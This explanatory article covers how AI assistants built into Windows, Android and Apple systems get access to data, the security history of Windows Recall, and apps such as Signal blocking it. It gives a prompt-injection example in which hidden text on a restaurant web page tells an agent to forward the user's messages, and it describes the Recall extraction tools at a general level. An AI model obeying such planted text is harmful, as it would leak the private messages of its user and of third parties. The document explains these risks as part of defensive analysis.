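# Permissions, visibility and opt-out for AI assistants built into operating systems

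## How operating systems grant access, and what an assistant changes

An operating system is the software that runs a computer or phone and controls what every other program on it may do. Since 2024, Microsoft, Google and Apple have been adding AI assistants to Windows, Android, iOS and macOS. These assistants can search a user's files and messages, view what is on the screen and operate other apps. A built-in assistant comes with the operating system or receives privileges from it that an app the user installs would not get. An agent is an assistant that carries out several steps by itself, such as opening an app, typing a message and sending it.

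The more an assistant built into an operating system can access, the more useful it is, so debate has mostly been about control: how the assistant gets access, what the user can see afterwards, and what happens when the user turns it off. The answers depend on operating system mechanisms that are much older than the assistants.

### Accounts, sandboxes and prompts

Operating systems introduced user accounts to keep people's files separate on shared computers. A program ran with the rights of whoever had started it. If a user could open a file, so could her word processor or a game she had copied from a friend.

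Phones dropped that arrangement and instead confine each app to an enclosure called a sandbox. According to Google's *Application Sandbox*, Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, so that one app cannot read another's data or dial the phone without permission. The kernel, the innermost part of the system, separates apps with the same mechanism that once separated human users. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that an iPhone app must go through a service provided by the system to reach anything beyond its own files.

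A sandboxed app needs a way to request access to things outside its sandbox. A permission is a right to a resource or an action that the operating system grants or refuses to a piece of software. Google's *Permissions on Android* sorts permissions by how much harm they could do. The system grants low-risk permissions when the user installs the app. The app must request access to contacts, location or the microphone while it is running, and the system then shows a permission prompt, a box with buttons to allow or deny access. The user grants a few unusually powerful permissions, such as drawing over other apps, with switches on a separate settings page.

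Desktop Windows kept the older arrangement for much longer. Microsoft acknowledged in *Public Preview* (2023), its announcement of a sandbox for conventional desktop programs, that a program running with the user's rights can give itself access to the user's information without consent. Such programs show no Windows permission prompts when they read personal data, and the system's privacy settings do not control that access, according to Microsoft's *Windows desktop apps and privacy*. Anyone who wants to restrict one must use the settings inside the program itself, as Microsoft's *Windows privacy settings that apps use* advises, which leaves the program's own developer in charge of the limit. (macOS sits in between: since 2019 it has asked before an app opens the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder.)

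The camera, microphone and location were a partial exception on Windows, with one switch for all desktop programs. A user who wanted video calls in Chrome had to let other desktop programs use the webcam too, as Windows Central's *Windows 11 is finally fixing a major desktop app privacy flaw* pointed out in August 2026. Separate switches for each program reached the Beta test version at the end of October, Huculak reported in *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* (2026), but they do not cover files. Microsoft promised phone-style prompts for files as well in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026), but set no date.

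Operating systems can also get a user's consent without a prompt. The 2023 sandbox, which is optional for developers and which Microsoft labels a preview in its documentation, does this through the "open" dialog. When a user picks a file there, the program gets access to that file only, and no permission prompt interrupts the work. This is probably the best idea in the whole area, but it depends on a person choosing the file. If an agent operates the dialog, the click is no evidence of what the user wanted.

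On Android, a built-in assistant can also hold permissions that no app from a store could obtain, and the manufacturer decides whether to grant them. Google lets device makers give these "privileged" permissions only to apps that they preinstall in a protected part of the system and name on an explicit list. Since Android 9, a phone will not start if a privileged permission is missing from that list, according to Google. Preinstalled apps do not automatically hold ordinary permissions, though Google allows exceptions for the default apps that handle core functions.

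### Routes into other apps

An assistant can access the contents of another app in several ways, which differ in how much control they give that app's developer. The simplest is to open documents directly from the disk, though on a phone the sandbox blocks most of this. The sandbox protects much less against screen capture, because whatever an app displays has already left its sandbox, and a program with permission to record the screen can normally capture a private chat as easily as a map. Accessibility services, which operating systems provide for screen readers and similar tools for disabled users, allow even more. Software with this access receives the text and buttons of other apps in structured form and can press the buttons.

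Developers can also let an assistant operate their app through declared actions, which are functions with defined inputs, such as "create a booking" (AppFunctions on Android, App Intents on Apple's systems, connectors on Windows). The assistant can use only those functions in the app. Where no such function exists, it can fall back on screen automation, reading the visible interface and simulating taps and typing. This works with apps whose developers never planned for it and may not want it, but the assistant has to see the screen at every step.

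These routes combine three powers that a careful user might want to grant separately: seeing information, storing it and acting on it. Ordinary permissions can already combine some of these powers. Google gives sending and receiving text messages as an example of permissions that may share a group, so a user may see both in one dialog, although reading incoming messages is very different from writing in someone's name. An accessibility service combines seeing and acting almost by definition.

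Storing data should require a separate decision because it allows harm to happen later. An assistant that reads a message and discards it exposes the message only briefly, but someone who breaks into the machine a year later can still search an archive of saved messages. Windows Recall, which saves screenshots so that the user can search them later, stores a great deal but does not itself operate apps.

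The timing of consent also matters. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise the page on the screen knows what is on the page. With continuous capture, which records in the background without a request each time, the user consents once to the recording of everything that later appears on the screen, including messages other people have not yet written.

An on-device model runs on the user's own computer or phone, while a cloud model receives the relevant text or images on a company's servers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of open-source agents, describes an architecture in which either kind can run behind the same interface. Where the model runs determines who handles the data during processing, but not what the assistant can reach, what it keeps, or what it sends out as part of its task. An agent with a purely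 local model can still email a private document to the wrong person.

### Permission, visibility and opt-out

Control over an assistant includes permission, visibility and opt-out, and a product can offer any one of these without the others. Permissions set, before the assistant acts, what it may access. Visibility lets the user find out what it did, ideally through an activity log, which is a readable record of what it accessed and changed. Opt-out lets the user turn off a feature that was on from the start, whereas an opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on.

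An agent's owner may approve access to mail, files and calendar during setup and then see only a final "done". Pirch and colleagues describe how the agent's internal message stream typically holds every tool call and its result, but how much of it the user sees depends on the software and its settings. In Windows, Microsoft instead intends to begin with visibility, by showing users and administrators how apps and agents behave. If it released only that stage, a user could watch a program read a folder but have no way to refuse it. The old Windows camera switch could block all desktop programs at once, but could not allow one and block another.

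Turning an assistant "off" can mean hiding its button, stopping it from collecting new data, deleting the data already stored, or removing the software from the machine. A setting that only hides the button can look exactly like one that removes the software.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book the restaurant Ana suggested and tell her." A person would do this in a few minutes without thinking of it as a series of accesses to data. The agent might do it as follows.

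| Step | Data used | Access needed | Other people's data touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out who Ana is | Contacts | Read contacts | Ana's details, and those of others in the address book |
| Find her suggestion | Messages, in whichever app she used | Read messages, by permission, declared action or sight of the screen | What Ana wrote, and what others wrote in the chats searched |
| Identify the restaurant | Its name, perhaps the user's location | Internet access, location | Possibly where Ana and the user plan to meet |
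| Choose a time | Calendar | Read calendar | Names and plans of people in other appointments |
| Make the booking | The user's name and phone number, sometimes a payment card | Declared action in a booking app, or screen automation | Any guests named in the booking |
| Tell Ana | Her number and the booking details | Send messages | Ana, who may take the text for the user's own words |

If the model runs in the cloud, much of this data, including other people's, may also pass through a company's servers. If the assistant has a memory, some of the data may remain in it after the meal. Ana, who sent a message to a friend, has not agreed to any of this.

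The example shows why permissions designed for single-purpose apps fit an assistant badly. The first problem is breadth. A weather app that requests access to email looks suspicious, and a user can refuse it, but an assistant has a plausible reason to request access to everything. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, under which software gets only the access its present task needs, and Google lists a similar aim, data minimization, among the goals of Android's permissions. The task here needs one message from Ana, but a permission to read messages typically gives access to all of them.

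The order of an agent's actions is also unknown in advance, because its model picks each step while running. Google advises developers to ask for access as late as possible, so an app that sends voice messages should request the microphone only once the user has pressed the button to send one. That works for an ordinary app because the developer knows what the button does. Pirch and colleagues note that the same "skill", a written description that tells an agent how to do a kind of task, can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. If Ana's suggestion is in a photo of a menu, for example, the agent needs access to the photo library. A system that asks every time such a need arises produces what the researchers call approval fatigue, and people start pressing "allow" without reading. Asking once at the start avoids that but grants far more access than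 most tasks will use.

The third problem is that the text an assistant reads can change what it does, which has no close parallel in ordinary apps. Prompt injection is text placed in a message, web page or screen that an AI model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, the restaurant's web page could contain a line in white type on a white background telling any AI assistant to forward the user's latest messages to a certain number. The user wouldn't see the line, but the agent would read it while looking for the opening hours.

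Pirch and colleagues compare the problem with one that processor designers have largely solved. Computers keep code and data in the same memory, and attackers used to insert code disguised as data. Designers responded by letting regions of memory be marked as data, which the processor would not execute. No such marking works reliably for a language model, because an instruction and a quotation of an instruction reach it as the same kind of text. The researchers regard filters against injection as useful but not as an enforceable boundary.

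### The deputy and the untrusted user

In the restaurant case, the agent would have permission both to read messages and to send them, which is all the attack requires, so a permission check would pass. This kind of failure has been known for decades as the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that the company Tymshare rented out to many customers. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and the compiler could also write to its own directory, which held the billing records. According to a retelling in the company TinyFish's newsletter, a user around 1977 named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler was allowed to write there, and the system could not tell on whose behalf it was writing.

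A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into misusing its rights. Hardy's subtitle points to capabilities as a remedy. With capabilities, whoever makes a request hands over the right to the file together with its name, so the deputy never has to use its own rights. This only partly solves the problem for an assistant. Tymshare's compiler received its file name from an identifiable customer, but an agent finds the user's wishes, Ana's message and the restaurant's web page in one stretch of text, and something would have to keep track of which words came from whom.

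Pirch and colleagues would enforce an agent's limits outside the model. They propose treating an agent as a small operating system in which the language model corresponds to an untrusted user. The program around the model, called the runtime, corresponds to the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, the limited set of requests through which ordinary programs reach files or the network, and the model's context corresponds to memory. An operating system is supposed to stay secure when a user falls for a phishing email, and an agent's limits should similarly hold when someone has manipulated its model. The runtime would check permissions at every tool call, give each tool only the data it needs, label text by origin, and keep a log that the agent cannot rewrite. None of the four agents they examined kept its tools' data separate in this way, and at least one serious attack succeeded against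 each agent.

Those were open-source agents that people install themselves, chosen partly for how exposed they are, so the result does not apply directly to Windows or Android. A company that owns the real kernel is better placed to enforce such limits than a volunteer project running on top of it. The analogy is also incomplete, because operating systems protect the machine and its other users from a careless user but do little to stop that user from deleting her own photos or sending her own letters to a stranger. An assistant working inside its owner's account can do its worst damage with rights the owner really has. Checks outside the model help only if someone has first given the assistant fewer rights than its owner, and few enough to matter for the task.

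## Windows Recall: from screenshots by default to an encrypted, opt-in record

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 together with Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a chip for running AI models locally. Recall saves a snapshot of the screen every few seconds, and users can later search these snapshots by describing what they remember seeing. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) likens it to a private "photographic memory". Almost all the trouble Recall has caused comes from the archive of snapshots and the question of who else can read it.

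### How Recall records and searches

A snapshot holds whatever was on the screen, so an ordinary day produces pictures of emails, bank pages, half-written letters and other people's messages. Software on the computer extracts and saves the text in each one. Recall also records the time, the window title and how long the user spent in each app.

Recall converts text and images into vectors so that users can search by meaning as well as by exact wording. Vectors are lists of numbers, and items with similar meanings get similar numbers. Recall also converts the search phrase into a vector and shows the snapshots whose vectors are closest to it. In the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*, Avram Piltch gives the example of someone who has forgotten which shop sold a red sofa she considered buying. She types "sofa" and gets a picture of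 the shop's page.

According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall records no sound or continuous video, needs no internet connection to save or analyse snapshots, and does not share them with Microsoft. It occasionally goes online to fetch the icons of websites that appear in them. The researchers who analysed Recall in 2024 worried that others could read what it stored, above all malware on the user's own computer.

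### What researchers found in the first design

Microsoft planned to release Recall on 18 June 2024 with recording switched on. Users could turn it off only after setting up the computer, as Brinkmann noted in *TotalRecall* (2024). This version also did not try to detect sensitive information. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont quoted a warning in Microsoft's FAQ that Recall would "not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers".

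Beaumont ran Recall before its release on a computer without the special chip. He described the results in June 2024 in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, whose full title adds that two lines of code were enough. Recall kept the text from the screenshots in an ordinary database file. Beaumont then tried a ready-made infostealer, a common type of malware that copies passwords and files and sends them to a criminal. Microsoft Defender detected it but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the malware had taken the Recall data, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced.

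Alexander Hagenah, an executive director at the Swiss financial infrastructure operator SIX Group, built a free tool called TotalRecall that used the same weakness to copy and search the archive. In a sample run covering 4 June 2024, the tool found 133 windows and 36 images, and the word "password" appeared 22 times in the extracted text, Cyber Security News reported. These figures come from a single demonstration, so they don't show what a typical archive contains. The tool did not have to defeat any protection, because it opened files that the user's account could open.

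Microsoft had nevertheless described the images as encrypted. Both statements can be true if Microsoft was referring to whole-disk encryption. This protects the files on a laptop stolen while switched off, but once the owner has signed in, Windows decrypts her files for any program she runs, including malware.

Beaumont compared Recall's data with the passwords saved in browsers, which infostealers had long targeted. With Recall, they could steal one database containing about three months of everything the victim had typed and viewed.

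### Withdrawal, rebuilding and release

On 7 June 2024 Microsoft promised that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that opening it would require Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN. It also said that snapshots would stay encrypted until the user signed in with Hello, and that it had encrypted the search index. Six days later it dropped the release date and moved Recall to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows.

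Microsoft attributed the retreat to its commitment to security and its wish for more feedback. CSO Online's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026) credits Hagenah with forcing the change. Beaumont's article appeared around the same time, amid a general outcry, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

In August, Microsoft told testers to expect Recall in October, as ITPro reported in *Windows Recall is launching in October*, but it missed that date too. On 27 September, the company had detailed a new design in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Among other changes, the design let users remove Recall, although Microsoft had recently confirmed that they could not, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft outlines Recall security*.

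Testers received the new version on 22 November 2024, and general release to Copilot+ PCs began in April 2025, eleven months after the announcement. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026) reports that the University of Pennsylvania's information security office strongly urged the university's Windows administrators that same April to disable Recall, citing "substantial and unacceptable" problems of security, legality and privacy.

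### The rebuilt design, step by step

When someone first opens Recall, it now asks for permission to save snapshots, and it saves none without it. People who share a computer each decide for their own account. An employer can forbid Recall but cannot turn on recording for an employee, and on company-managed computers Windows removes Recall unless the administrator allows it, according to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*. Requiring consent is the most effective of the changes because it protects people who have never heard of Recall, but it does nothing for people whose messages appear on the screen of someone who has opted in.

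Recall also requires two older protections before it saves anything, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). BitLocker encrypts the whole disk, and Secure Boot checks the software that starts the computer, which makes it harder for malware to load before Windows.

The user then has to pass Windows Hello each time she opens Recall or changes its settings. This is meant to stop someone else from using Recall when she leaves her computer unlocked. The user must first register a face or fingerprint, but can use a PIN afterwards. Microsoft justifies this by the risk of losing the data if a sensor breaks. The PIN weakens the protection considerably. Piltch opened his archive with a four-digit PIN, and he also viewed it from another computer through the remote-access program TeamViewer. A partner or colleague who has seen someone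 type a PIN could therefore read months of that person's activity.

Each snapshot has its own encryption key. The keys depend on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that protects cryptographic secrets, and on the user's Windows Hello identity. Files copied to another machine should be useless there, and other users of the same computer should not be able to decrypt them. Piltch tried to open the database and the image files directly in December 2024 and failed, whereas the same database had opened in a free viewer that spring. He acknowledged that his test was modest.

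Recall decrypts its data inside an enclave, an area of memory that even Windows cannot normally read. The hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, isolates the enclave from everything else, including programs with administrator rights and the Windows kernel. David Weston, Microsoft's vice president for operating system security, discussed the design with Windows Central (2024), which compared the enclave to a secure virtual machine, a computer simulated inside the computer. An attacker who has taken over Windows should still find only encrypted data.

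In the sofa search, the user opens Recall and looks into the camera, and Windows Hello authorises the session. Her search phrase goes into the enclave, where Recall compares it with the index and decrypts the matching snapshots. The results pass to a background program, the Snapshot Service, which Windows protects from other software with the technique it uses for antivirus programs. They then appear in a window that runs outside the enclave. Microsoft labelled this window "untrusted" when it published the design.

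Some smaller measures also limit what malware could do. The authorisation expires after a time, and the enclave restricts how many requests it will answer. Recall keeps its security settings in a separate protected store and returns to secure defaults if it detects tampering there, so a malicious program should not be able to start recording or empty the list of excluded apps without the user noticing. Microsoft's own attack team examined the design for months, and the company hired an outside firm, which it did not name, for a separate review.

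The enclave's security depends on the hardware beneath it. In 2026, researchers at the University of Birmingham found that the Windows protection underlying enclaves relies on what the computer's memory modules report about themselves. According to the university's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access*, Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA sell at least one product line whose configuration chip anyone with sufficient access can rewrite. This threatens the promise that an administrator cannot reach the protected memory. The attack is much harder than opening a database file, and an ordinary infostealer would be unlikely to use it.

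### Filters for secrets and exclusions for apps

The filters prevent some snapshots from being saved at all, so they would limit the damage if every other protection failed, including the encryption that restricts who can read saved snapshots.

The sensitive-information filter is on by default. It uses technology from Purview, Microsoft's product for protecting company data, to look for passwords, credit card numbers and national identity numbers. When it detects such information, Recall does not save the snapshot. Piltch tested the filter twice, in December 2024 for Tom's Hardware and in August 2025 for The Register. PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* and TechRadar's *Don't trust Windows 11's Recall feature?* describe the second test.

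| On the screen | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment pages of two online shops | December 2024 | Recall saved no card details |
| Card number in Notepad beside the words "Capital One Visa" | December 2024 | Recall saved it |
| Name, birth date and Social Security number in a PDF loan form | December 2024 | Recall saved them |
| Home-made web page asking for a credit card number | December 2024 | Recall saved the completed form |
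| Text file with a list of usernames and passwords | August 2025 | Recall saved it |
| Partly covered passport photo | August 2025 | Recall saved it |

The filter worked in two of five cases in the first test and did better in the second. Piltch credited it with keeping out financial data, "some" passwords and "most instances" of Social Security numbers, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers*. The filter usually succeeded when a word such as "password" or "pay" was also on the screen, and often failed otherwise.

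One journalist chose all these cases, some of them to trick the filter, so they cannot be used to estimate its error rate. But people do keep passwords in text files and fill in loan forms as PDFs. TechRadar was more forgiving about the password list because such words could be anything. That is a fair point, since a good password has no recognizable pattern. Microsoft admits that the filter misses things and asks users to report them.

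A miss is also more serious here than in a spam filter. Recall can take a picture every five seconds, so it may capture a page left open for a minute up to a dozen times, and anything the filter misses stays in the archive until it expires or the user deletes it.

Users can also exclude particular apps and websites, and these rules are more predictable because they do not depend on inferring what a picture contains. Microsoft lists their gaps in *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*. Website exclusions work in Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome. In other browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, Recall leaves out private browsing windows but cannot exclude a particular site. Excluding a bank's main address also excludes its subdomains. But a snapshot can still show a post from an excluded social network if a news article embeds it, or the name of an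 excluded site in background tabs or the browser's history.

Users who want to be sure can exclude the whole browser, but they then lose much of what makes Recall useful. Apps don't appear in the list until they are installed, so users have to remember to exclude a new messaging app after installing it. Recall automatically skips some apps, as well as films and other copy-protected material. A few developers, including the makers of Signal and the Brave browser, have blocked Recall in their own apps.

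Microsoft describes a function for companies that blacks out documents labelled highly confidential, such as a salary spreadsheet, while saving the rest of the screen. Rules of this kind for Recall were due from April 2026 for Purview customers, but they are off until an administrator sets them up, as itelio notes in *Microsoft Purview compliance portal*. Private users have no comparable way to exclude a single document.

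### How long snapshots stay, and what "off" does

The space Windows reserves for snapshots depends first on the size of the disk: 25 gigabytes on a computer with 256 gigabytes of storage, 75 on one with 512 and 150 on one with a terabyte or more, according to the policy text *Set maximum storage for snapshots used by Recall*. When the space runs out, Recall deletes the oldest snapshots.

Pureinfotech's *Build 26120.4441 (KB5060816) for Windows 11 new features and changes (Beta)* reports that a 2025 test version changed how long Recall keeps snapshots by default, from unlimited to 90 days. Administrators can choose a period between 30 and 180 days. At one snapshot every five seconds, an eight-hour day could produce up to 5,760 snapshots, and 90 such days about half a million. Few people could say what is in that many pictures, which makes it difficult to delete the right ones.

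Recall users can delete a single snapshot, a span of time, everything from one app or website, or the entire archive. A "Reset Recall" button deletes the archive and clears the settings. Deleting by app is the most useful option because it lets users remove snapshots of an app they forgot to exclude. Recall shows how many snapshots will be deleted and lets users add the app to the exclusion list afterwards.

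Users can pause snapshots for a while, turn off the "Save snapshots" switch until they choose to turn it back on, or remove Recall through the list of optional Windows features. Deleting old snapshots is a separate command, so they may remain after a user turns off the switch. Many built-in features can't be removed this way, and Microsoft allowed it for Recall only after the criticism of 2024.

An icon near the clock shows when Recall is recording, and it changes when the user pauses recording or a filter is active. This gives users good visibility into recording, but the icon doesn't show when the archive is being read. It would not change if another program obtained the archive.

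### TotalRecall Reloaded

A year after the general release, Hagenah published a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. It waits until the user opens Recall and passes Windows Hello, then takes the decrypted content from the program that displays the timeline. It does not break the encryption or the enclave, both of which Hagenah considers well made. Windows does not protect the timeline program from the user's other software the way it protects the Snapshot Service, so malware running under the user's account can reach it without administrator rights. The tool can extract everything Recall has captured, not just what the user was looking for.

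Hagenah compared Recall's security to a titanium vault door set in a drywall partition, as iTnews reported in *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. He also found that, without any sign-in, software running under the user's account could obtain the latest snapshots and some information about the database, and could delete the entire archive, according to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*. Deleting the archive doesn't reveal private data, but it could destroy evidence after a break-in.

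CSO Online also cites Beaumont, who tested the current version separately. He wrote on 11 March 2026 that an ordinary program run by the user could read the database, and that no security software had raised an alarm. His short social media post gives less detail than Hagenah's published code, but the two agree on what matters most to a user, that an ordinary program can read Recall's data.

Hagenah had sent Microsoft his source code and instructions on 6 March. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, finding that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". In public comments quoted in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*, Weston said that it involved no "bypass of a security boundary or unauthorized access to data", and that the authorisation expires and repeated requests are limited.

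### Was it a security flaw?

A security boundary is a separation that the software's maker promises to defend, so any way across it counts as a flaw to fix. Windows has such boundaries between user accounts and between ordinary programs and the kernel, but it has never had one between conventional programs run by the same user. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains that Windows deliberately lets programs interact, and that antivirus software relies on this. By that standard, Microsoft classified the finding correctly, because Hagenah's tool gained no rights beyond those the user already had.

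Microsoft could add that a computer with malware on it is already seriously compromised, because the malware can read documents, record keystrokes and take its own screenshots. If every such ability counted as a vulnerability, the company would have to redesign how desktop programs work, and an optional feature would be an odd place to start.

Hagenah's demonstration is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft promised for Recall in particular. In September 2024 the company wrote that the expiring authorisation "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with a user's sign-in, which is how the demonstration works. "Restricts" is weaker than "prevents", and Microsoft disclosed in the same document that the display window was untrusted, so a security engineer could have inferred that such an attack was possible. Microsoft's claim there that the only information leaving the enclave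 is what the user requests while actively using Recall is harder to defend. It cannot be right if another program can make the request after the user has signed in, because Recall then becomes a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

Malware can take screenshots without Recall, but only of what happens after it arrives. With Recall, malware that arrives on Tuesday can also obtain a record of what the user did in the preceding three months, including a message she deleted or a medical result she opened once in the browser and never saved. No other file on most people's computers contains anything like it. Malware in an account can usually reach whatever the account can reach, so an infection is much more harmful when the account holds a Recall archive.

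Even against this kind of attack, however, the rebuilt design is much better than the first. In Beaumont's 2024 test, ten minutes were enough to lose everything. Now most of the archive stays closed until the user opens it, so malware has to remain on the machine undetected until then. That could take weeks if the user opens Recall once a month, but someone who uses it every hour gets little added protection, so the design protects people least when they find Recall most useful.

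Recall's archive should be safe from someone who steals the laptop, another person with an account on it, and a program that only copies files. Its protections can be expected only to delay malware running under the user's own account, which could copy out anything in the archive the next time the user signs in to Recall. Exclusions and a short retention period limit what such malware can take, but a stronger Windows password does not help against it.

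Hagenah thinks Microsoft could do more with moderate effort. He told CSO Online that it would be "fairly straightforward" to give the display program the same kind of protection as the rest, which would block his particular method. A lasting fix, which he concedes is a bigger job, would have to draw the timeline inside a protected program so that unprotected software never held the decrypted screenshots. PC Gamer supposed that a full fix would mean rebuilding the foundations of Windows, but the smaller one would not. Microsoft could make the smaller fix without calling the issue a vulnerability, and it is hard to see a good reason not to.

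There is less evidence of actual crime. GeekWire wrote in April 2026 that malicious hackers had already produced code to steal Recall's screenshots, but it cited a technical description by Beaumont, not any victims. The same month, Hagenah described a realistic risk of targeted surveillance and said he had published his code so that security companies could learn to detect the method before criminals adopted it. Recall is still a poor target for mass theft because so few computers have an archive.

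### Availability in 2026, and Context Vault

Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs. In April 2026, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it, according to GeekWire. The share using it is probably far lower, because users must also opt in. Neither GeekWire nor Microsoft's user documentation gives a count of people who have turned Recall on. More than a year after the general release, Microsoft still labelled it a preview, including on its training page *What is Recall (preview)?*.

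Recall's future has been uncertain for most of the year. Windows Central reported in January 2026 that Microsoft was rethinking the feature as part of a broader retreat from AI in Windows. In April, Huculak wrote in *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks* (2026) that the company meant to reshape Recall, perhaps under another name, rather than abandon it. He added that security was only one reason, as Microsoft had acknowledged that the current version had not been received as it had hoped. By November, FinanzNachrichten's *Windows 11* (2026) had reported a wider rollout after some changes.

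In October 2026 the website Windows Latest found a different kind of memory app in testing. Its test name is Context Vault and its internal code name is Project Pantheon, according to Sina's *微软测试Pantheon新AI应用，定位Win11的“第二大脑”* (2026). The app does not record the screen automatically. Instead, users add items by hand and later search them through a chat, according to Huculak's *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (2026).

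Adding items by hand avoids several of Recall's problems. As in the "open" dialog for files, choosing an item also gives the app permission to use it. The app needs no filter to detect passwords on screen, since users are unlikely to save a payment page by accident. The archive would contain only things its owner once thought worth keeping, and she would probably remember roughly what was in it. But she would lose the service Recall was built to provide, which is finding things she didn't save because she didn't yet know she would want them again, such as the page with the red sofa.

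The new app may also give up local storage, which was a sound part of Recall's design from the beginning. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes it as a cloud program with no launch date so far. If Microsoft releases it that way, the saved material would go to the company's servers, while Recall's snapshots stay on the user's computer. An enclave on the laptop would then no longer be the main protection, and users would instead have to ask how long Microsoft keeps the material and what access its staff have.

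The first reactions were unenthusiastic. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* quotes one person who had "literally never" wanted a tool like Recall, or this version of it.

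## Signal against Recall: apps and people who did not consent

Signal is an encrypted messaging app run by a nonprofit, and journalists, officials and human rights workers rely on it for private conversations. When turned on, Recall would save an open Signal chat to its archive, like anything else on the screen. The computer's owner could prevent this by adding Signal to Recall's list of excluded apps, but neither Signal's developers nor the people writing to her could add it for her.

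Signal began blocking Recall in its Windows app on 21 May 2025. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) describes the method, which comes from the film business. Windows lets an app mark a window as protected so that its contents appear only on the monitor, and video services use this to stop viewers from recording films. Once Signal marks its window, a Recall snapshot shows a blank rectangle where the chat was. Signal calls the setting "Screen security" and turns it on by default on Windows 11.

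Windows also lets a web browser mark a window as private, so that Recall skips it while ordinary screenshots still work. According to Microsoft's guidance for browser developers, this works only for apps that have registered with Windows to open web links, so Signal would have had to present itself as a browser to use it. For every other app, Microsoft still recommends blocking screen capture altogether.

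Because Signal blocks screen capture by default, users must now change a setting before they can take a screenshot of a threatening message to show the police or share the chat window in a video call. Signal also warned that screen readers and magnifiers might not work properly. It published no test results, and the effect probably varies. A magnifier has to copy the picture on the screen, but a screen reader can often get the text through an accessibility service, which the block may not affect. If the text stays available that way, an agent with the same accessibility access could read the chat too.

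Users can turn off Signal's protection after confirming a warning. Someone who turns it off to use a magnifier also lets Recall capture Signal, unless she excludes Signal in Recall's settings.

### Brave, AdGuard and Microsoft's later tools

The browser Brave followed in July 2025 with version 1.81. Because it is a browser, it could block Recall precisely, by telling Windows that every tab is private, whether or not the user has opened a private window. Sahib, in *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*, gives partner violence as one reason, since a browsing history saved on a shared computer can endanger someone. Screenshots and screen readers still work, and users can turn Recall back on in Brave. TechSpot's *Privacy apps Signal, Brave, and AdGuard push back against Windows Recall* (2025) identifies the Windows function Brave uses as SetInputScope.

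AdGuard, which makes software that blocks ads and trackers, turns off Recall for the whole computer, including for apps whose developers have never heard of Recall. AdGuard added this setting in version 7.21 for Windows and switches it on automatically with its tracking protection. But Recall is already off unless the user opts in, so the setting mainly helps people who worry that Microsoft, or someone else with access to the computer, will turn Recall on.

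Brave's method is the best of the three for an individual app because it blocks background recording but still lets users take their own screenshots. It also shows that Windows can tell the two apart, so Microsoft's decision to limit the tool to browsers is a policy choice. Sahib asked the company to extend the tool to all developers who care about privacy.

Microsoft's *Provide sensitivity labels to Recall with UserActivity ContentInfo* describes a newer, different option for developers, which lets an app report that the open document is sensitive, not sensitive or undetermined. If it is sensitive, Recall checks whether it may save the window with the organisation's data-loss software, which companies use to stop confidential files from leaking. Microsoft's *Recall DLP Provider API* lists the possible results: allow, allow and log, warn, or block. Like the Purview rules for labelled documents,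 this depends on an administrator, so it does little to protect a private chat at home.

Recall does not capture content marked "undetermined" until the app reports a final status, so a messaging app such as Signal could perhaps keep its chats out of Recall by leaving them undetermined permanently. In its instructions, Microsoft does not describe this use or promise that it would work on a home computer. It would be another workaround that Microsoft could close with an update.

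### Whittaker's argument

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, makes a broader argument that applies to any agent with system privileges:

- End-to-end encryption protects messages on their way between devices.
- A useful agent needs to read those messages on the device, in unencrypted form.
- An agent with system privileges can do so.
- Encryption therefore no longer assures privacy.

In end-to-end encryption, by definition, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device holds the key to unscramble it, so the company in between carries text it cannot read. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) explain in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that outsiders must not be able to learn even the first letter of a message. But the message must appear unencrypted on the recipient's screen so that she can read it.

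How much an agent needs to read depends on its task. Whittaker told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that an agent would need access to a user's Signal contacts and messages. She later discussed a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, that Copilot could do people's Christmas shopping by following their family group chats. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she said this would require access to things including her credit card, browser, Signal, home address and calendar, and called it "a kind of a backdoor". An agent that chooses presents based on family chats has to read those chats, but one that books Ana's restaurant needs only a single message.

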